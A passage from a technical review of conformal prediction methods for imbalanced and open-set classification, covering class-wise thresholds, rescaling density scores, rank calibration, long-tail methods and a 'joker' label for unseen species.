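| ImageNet | 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |
| iNaturalist | 20 | 7.0 / 3.1 | 7.8 / 364 | 6.4 / 3.4 |
| iNaturalist | 75 | 7.0 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 55.3 | 5.3 / 3.8 |

Grouping keeps the sets small and brings most classes closer to the target than a single threshold does. In a separate test with one threshold, marginal coverage on ImageNet was 89.8 percent, but coverage was 50.8 percent for water jugs and 99.2 percent for flamingos. The coverage gap is slightly unfair to class-by-class thresholds because it counts too much coverage as an error. A class that appears in every set has 100 percent coverage, which counts as a ten-point error. Such classes account for about 3.3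 of the 7.7 points in the first row.

Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten calibration examples, grouping classes from about 20 examples upwards, and a separate threshold for each class when even the rarest has about 100. These cutoffs come from their own data and scores.

### Why raw densities cannot be pooled

All the scores in that study came from a classifier's probabilities, which lie between zero and one in every class. Density values have no common scale across classes. If one class spreads twice as widely as another in each of $d$ features, its density is lower by a factor of $2^d$, even though neither class is more unusual.

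With many features, small differences in spread between classes cause large differences in log density. In a class with 2,048 independent, normally distributed features, the log density varies between examples with a standard deviation of 32. A second class with 5 percent more spread has log densities about 100 lower, so almost all of its members rank below almost all members of the first class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a pooled threshold could achieve 95 percent marginal coverage while rejecting nearly every member of the 50 most spread-out classes and almost no other examples.

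Grouping by quantiles would separate such classes, but few might have densities similar enough to share a group, and the null cluster's overall threshold would be meaningless. The scores therefore need rescaling first. The user can subtract the mean of the class's log densities from each log density and divide by their standard deviation, or divide each neighbour distance by the class's typical one. Squared Mahalanobis distances computed with each class's own covariance are already on a common scale if the classes are normally distributed.

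The averages and standard deviations must come from the examples used for density estimation, because estimating them from the calibration set would break the guarantee. Each example must be left out when its own score is computed. The estimates are also uncertain for a class with five examples, so pooling reduces the need for data but does not remove it.

### Rank calibration and long-tail methods

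*Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*, by Shi, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), adds a second condition for each class. A label enters the set only if its score passes the class's threshold and the classifier ranks it among its top $k_y$ labels. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, so the set may miss the true label for at most 10 percent of each class's inputs, and the classifier ranks label $y$ outside its top three for 4 percent of the inputs in class $y$. With $k_y=3$, the score threshold may then exclude the true label for another 6 percent.

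The rank condition removes labels that pass their thresholds but that the classifier ranks below many others. Shi and colleagues report prediction sets 26 percent smaller on average than those of earlier class-wise methods across four imbalanced datasets, or 35 percent smaller without CIFAR-10. Their theorem assumes the class's top-$k$ error is known, but a user has to estimate it. The method also needs more calibration data. In the example, a permitted miss rate of 6 percent raises the minimum from 9 examples to 16.

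They tested scores based on classifier probabilities. The rank condition might help a density rule more, because the rule would check an outlier against only the few regions whose labels rank highly instead of all 1,000. With the top five labels and an acceptance probability of 0.001 per region, the probability that no region accepts the outlier would be 0.995 instead of 0.368. The 0.995 is too optimistic, because the labels a classifier ranks highest are probably the ones whose regions are most likely to accept the input, and because the lower score thresholds would enlarge every region. The rank condition alone could never flag an outlier, because some label always ranks first.

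*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) studies data in which a few "head" classes supply most of the examples and many "tail" classes supply few. With a single threshold, coverage tends to be above the target for head classes and below it for tail classes. The paper's method, TACP, adds a penalty to the score of a head class when the classifier ranks it low. This removes some head labels from the prediction sets, so the shared threshold must loosen to maintain marginal coverage, which adds more tail labels. A second version, sTACP, makes the penalty proportional to each class's frequency. Neither version guarantees coverage for individual classes.

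On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, TACP reduced the gap between head and tail coverage from 2.18 to 1.11 percentage points, while the average prediction set shrank from 36.4 to 34.0 labels. For individual classes, sTACP reduced the average gap from 19.0 to 15.9 points. Much of the remaining gap may be noise. One of the two ImageNet versions has only 2,453 test images for 1,000 classes, and a class with two test images and a true coverage of exactly 90 percent would show an average gap of 16 points by chance.

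Octadion and colleagues find the same problem more generally. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not show any improvement in the worst class's coverage, even when they chose thresholds by looking at the test labels. A method may therefore appear to fail on rare classes only because there are too few test examples.

Their own method handles classes with no calibration examples. It predicts how far a class's threshold should differ from the common one, mainly from the weights of the classifier's last layer. Classes whose weight vectors have close neighbours are easy to confuse and tend to need a more lenient threshold. A regression learns this relation from classes that have calibration data, and a final adjustment to all thresholds restores marginal coverage.

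On 300 ImageNet classes without calibration data, this method raised the coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points at the same average set size, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 11.0. For one of these classes, coverage rose from 65.8 to 75.0 percent. The gain was 1.9 points on Pl@ntNet-300K and zero on iNaturalist-2018, where the regression predicted thresholds least accurately. The method applies only about a tenth of each predicted correction because a single bad prediction can greatly reduce worst-class coverage. Applying the corrections in full lowered worst-class coverage by 58 points.

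Neither method has results for density scores. Liu and colleagues and Octadion and colleagues both used scores computed from the classifier's probabilities. Applying the second method to density scores would take some care, because a class's density threshold depends on how its examples spread in feature space, and the last layer's weights describe that spread only indirectly.

### Labels that have not appeared yet

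A catalogue of species is rarely complete, so some new inputs belong to classes with no examples. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), includes such inputs in the coverage target. A prediction set that can contain only known labels always misses a new one. If new labels appear with probability 0.5, coverage can't exceed 50 percent, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In one of the paper's models, that probability is 0.5 after 100 observations.

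The remedy is an extra "joker" label that stands for every class not yet seen. To decide whether the joker belongs in the set, the method tests the hypothesis that the next label is new. The simplest version uses only the labels. If $S$ labels have appeared exactly once among $n$ examples, its p-value is

$$\frac{S+1}{n+1}.$$

This is nearly the same as an estimate by Good and Turing, who used the share of species seen exactly once to predict how often a new species will turn up. Because the examples are exchangeable, the new one is no more likely than any other to be the only one with its label.

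Suppose a naturalist has 999 photographs and wants 90 percent coverage. Of the 10 percentage points of permitted misses, 4 are set aside for new species and 6 for the choice among known species. If 29 species appear exactly once, the p-value for a new species is 0.03. This is below 0.04, so the prediction set can leave out the joker, which stands for any new species. If 59 species appear exactly once, the p-value is 0.06 and the joker stays in. This p-value is the same for every photograph, but Xie and colleagues also describe a version that uses each photograph's features, so the joker can appear only where a photograph looks unfamiliar.

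They also change how the data are split. A random split may put the only example of a rare species into the calibration set, where the classifier can't learn from it. Their selective split puts examples with rare labels in the training set more often and reweights the calibration examples to keep the guarantee. In simulated and real data, the method reached the target coverage where existing methods fell short, and its prediction sets were often more informative than those from a random split. Their experiments used scores from classifier probabilities, but the feature-based test accepts any novelty score that treats the examples symmetrically, so the score could come from a density.

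The joker has a coverage guarantee that the empty set lacks, but the guarantee assumes that new classes will keep appearing as they did in the past. ImageNet violates this assumption because its creators chose the 1,000 classes first and then collected hundreds of images for each. No label appears only once, so the simple p-value is less than one in a million and the method would leave the joker out of every set. Given the photograph of Ali and Liston, it would return only ImageNet labels or an empty set.
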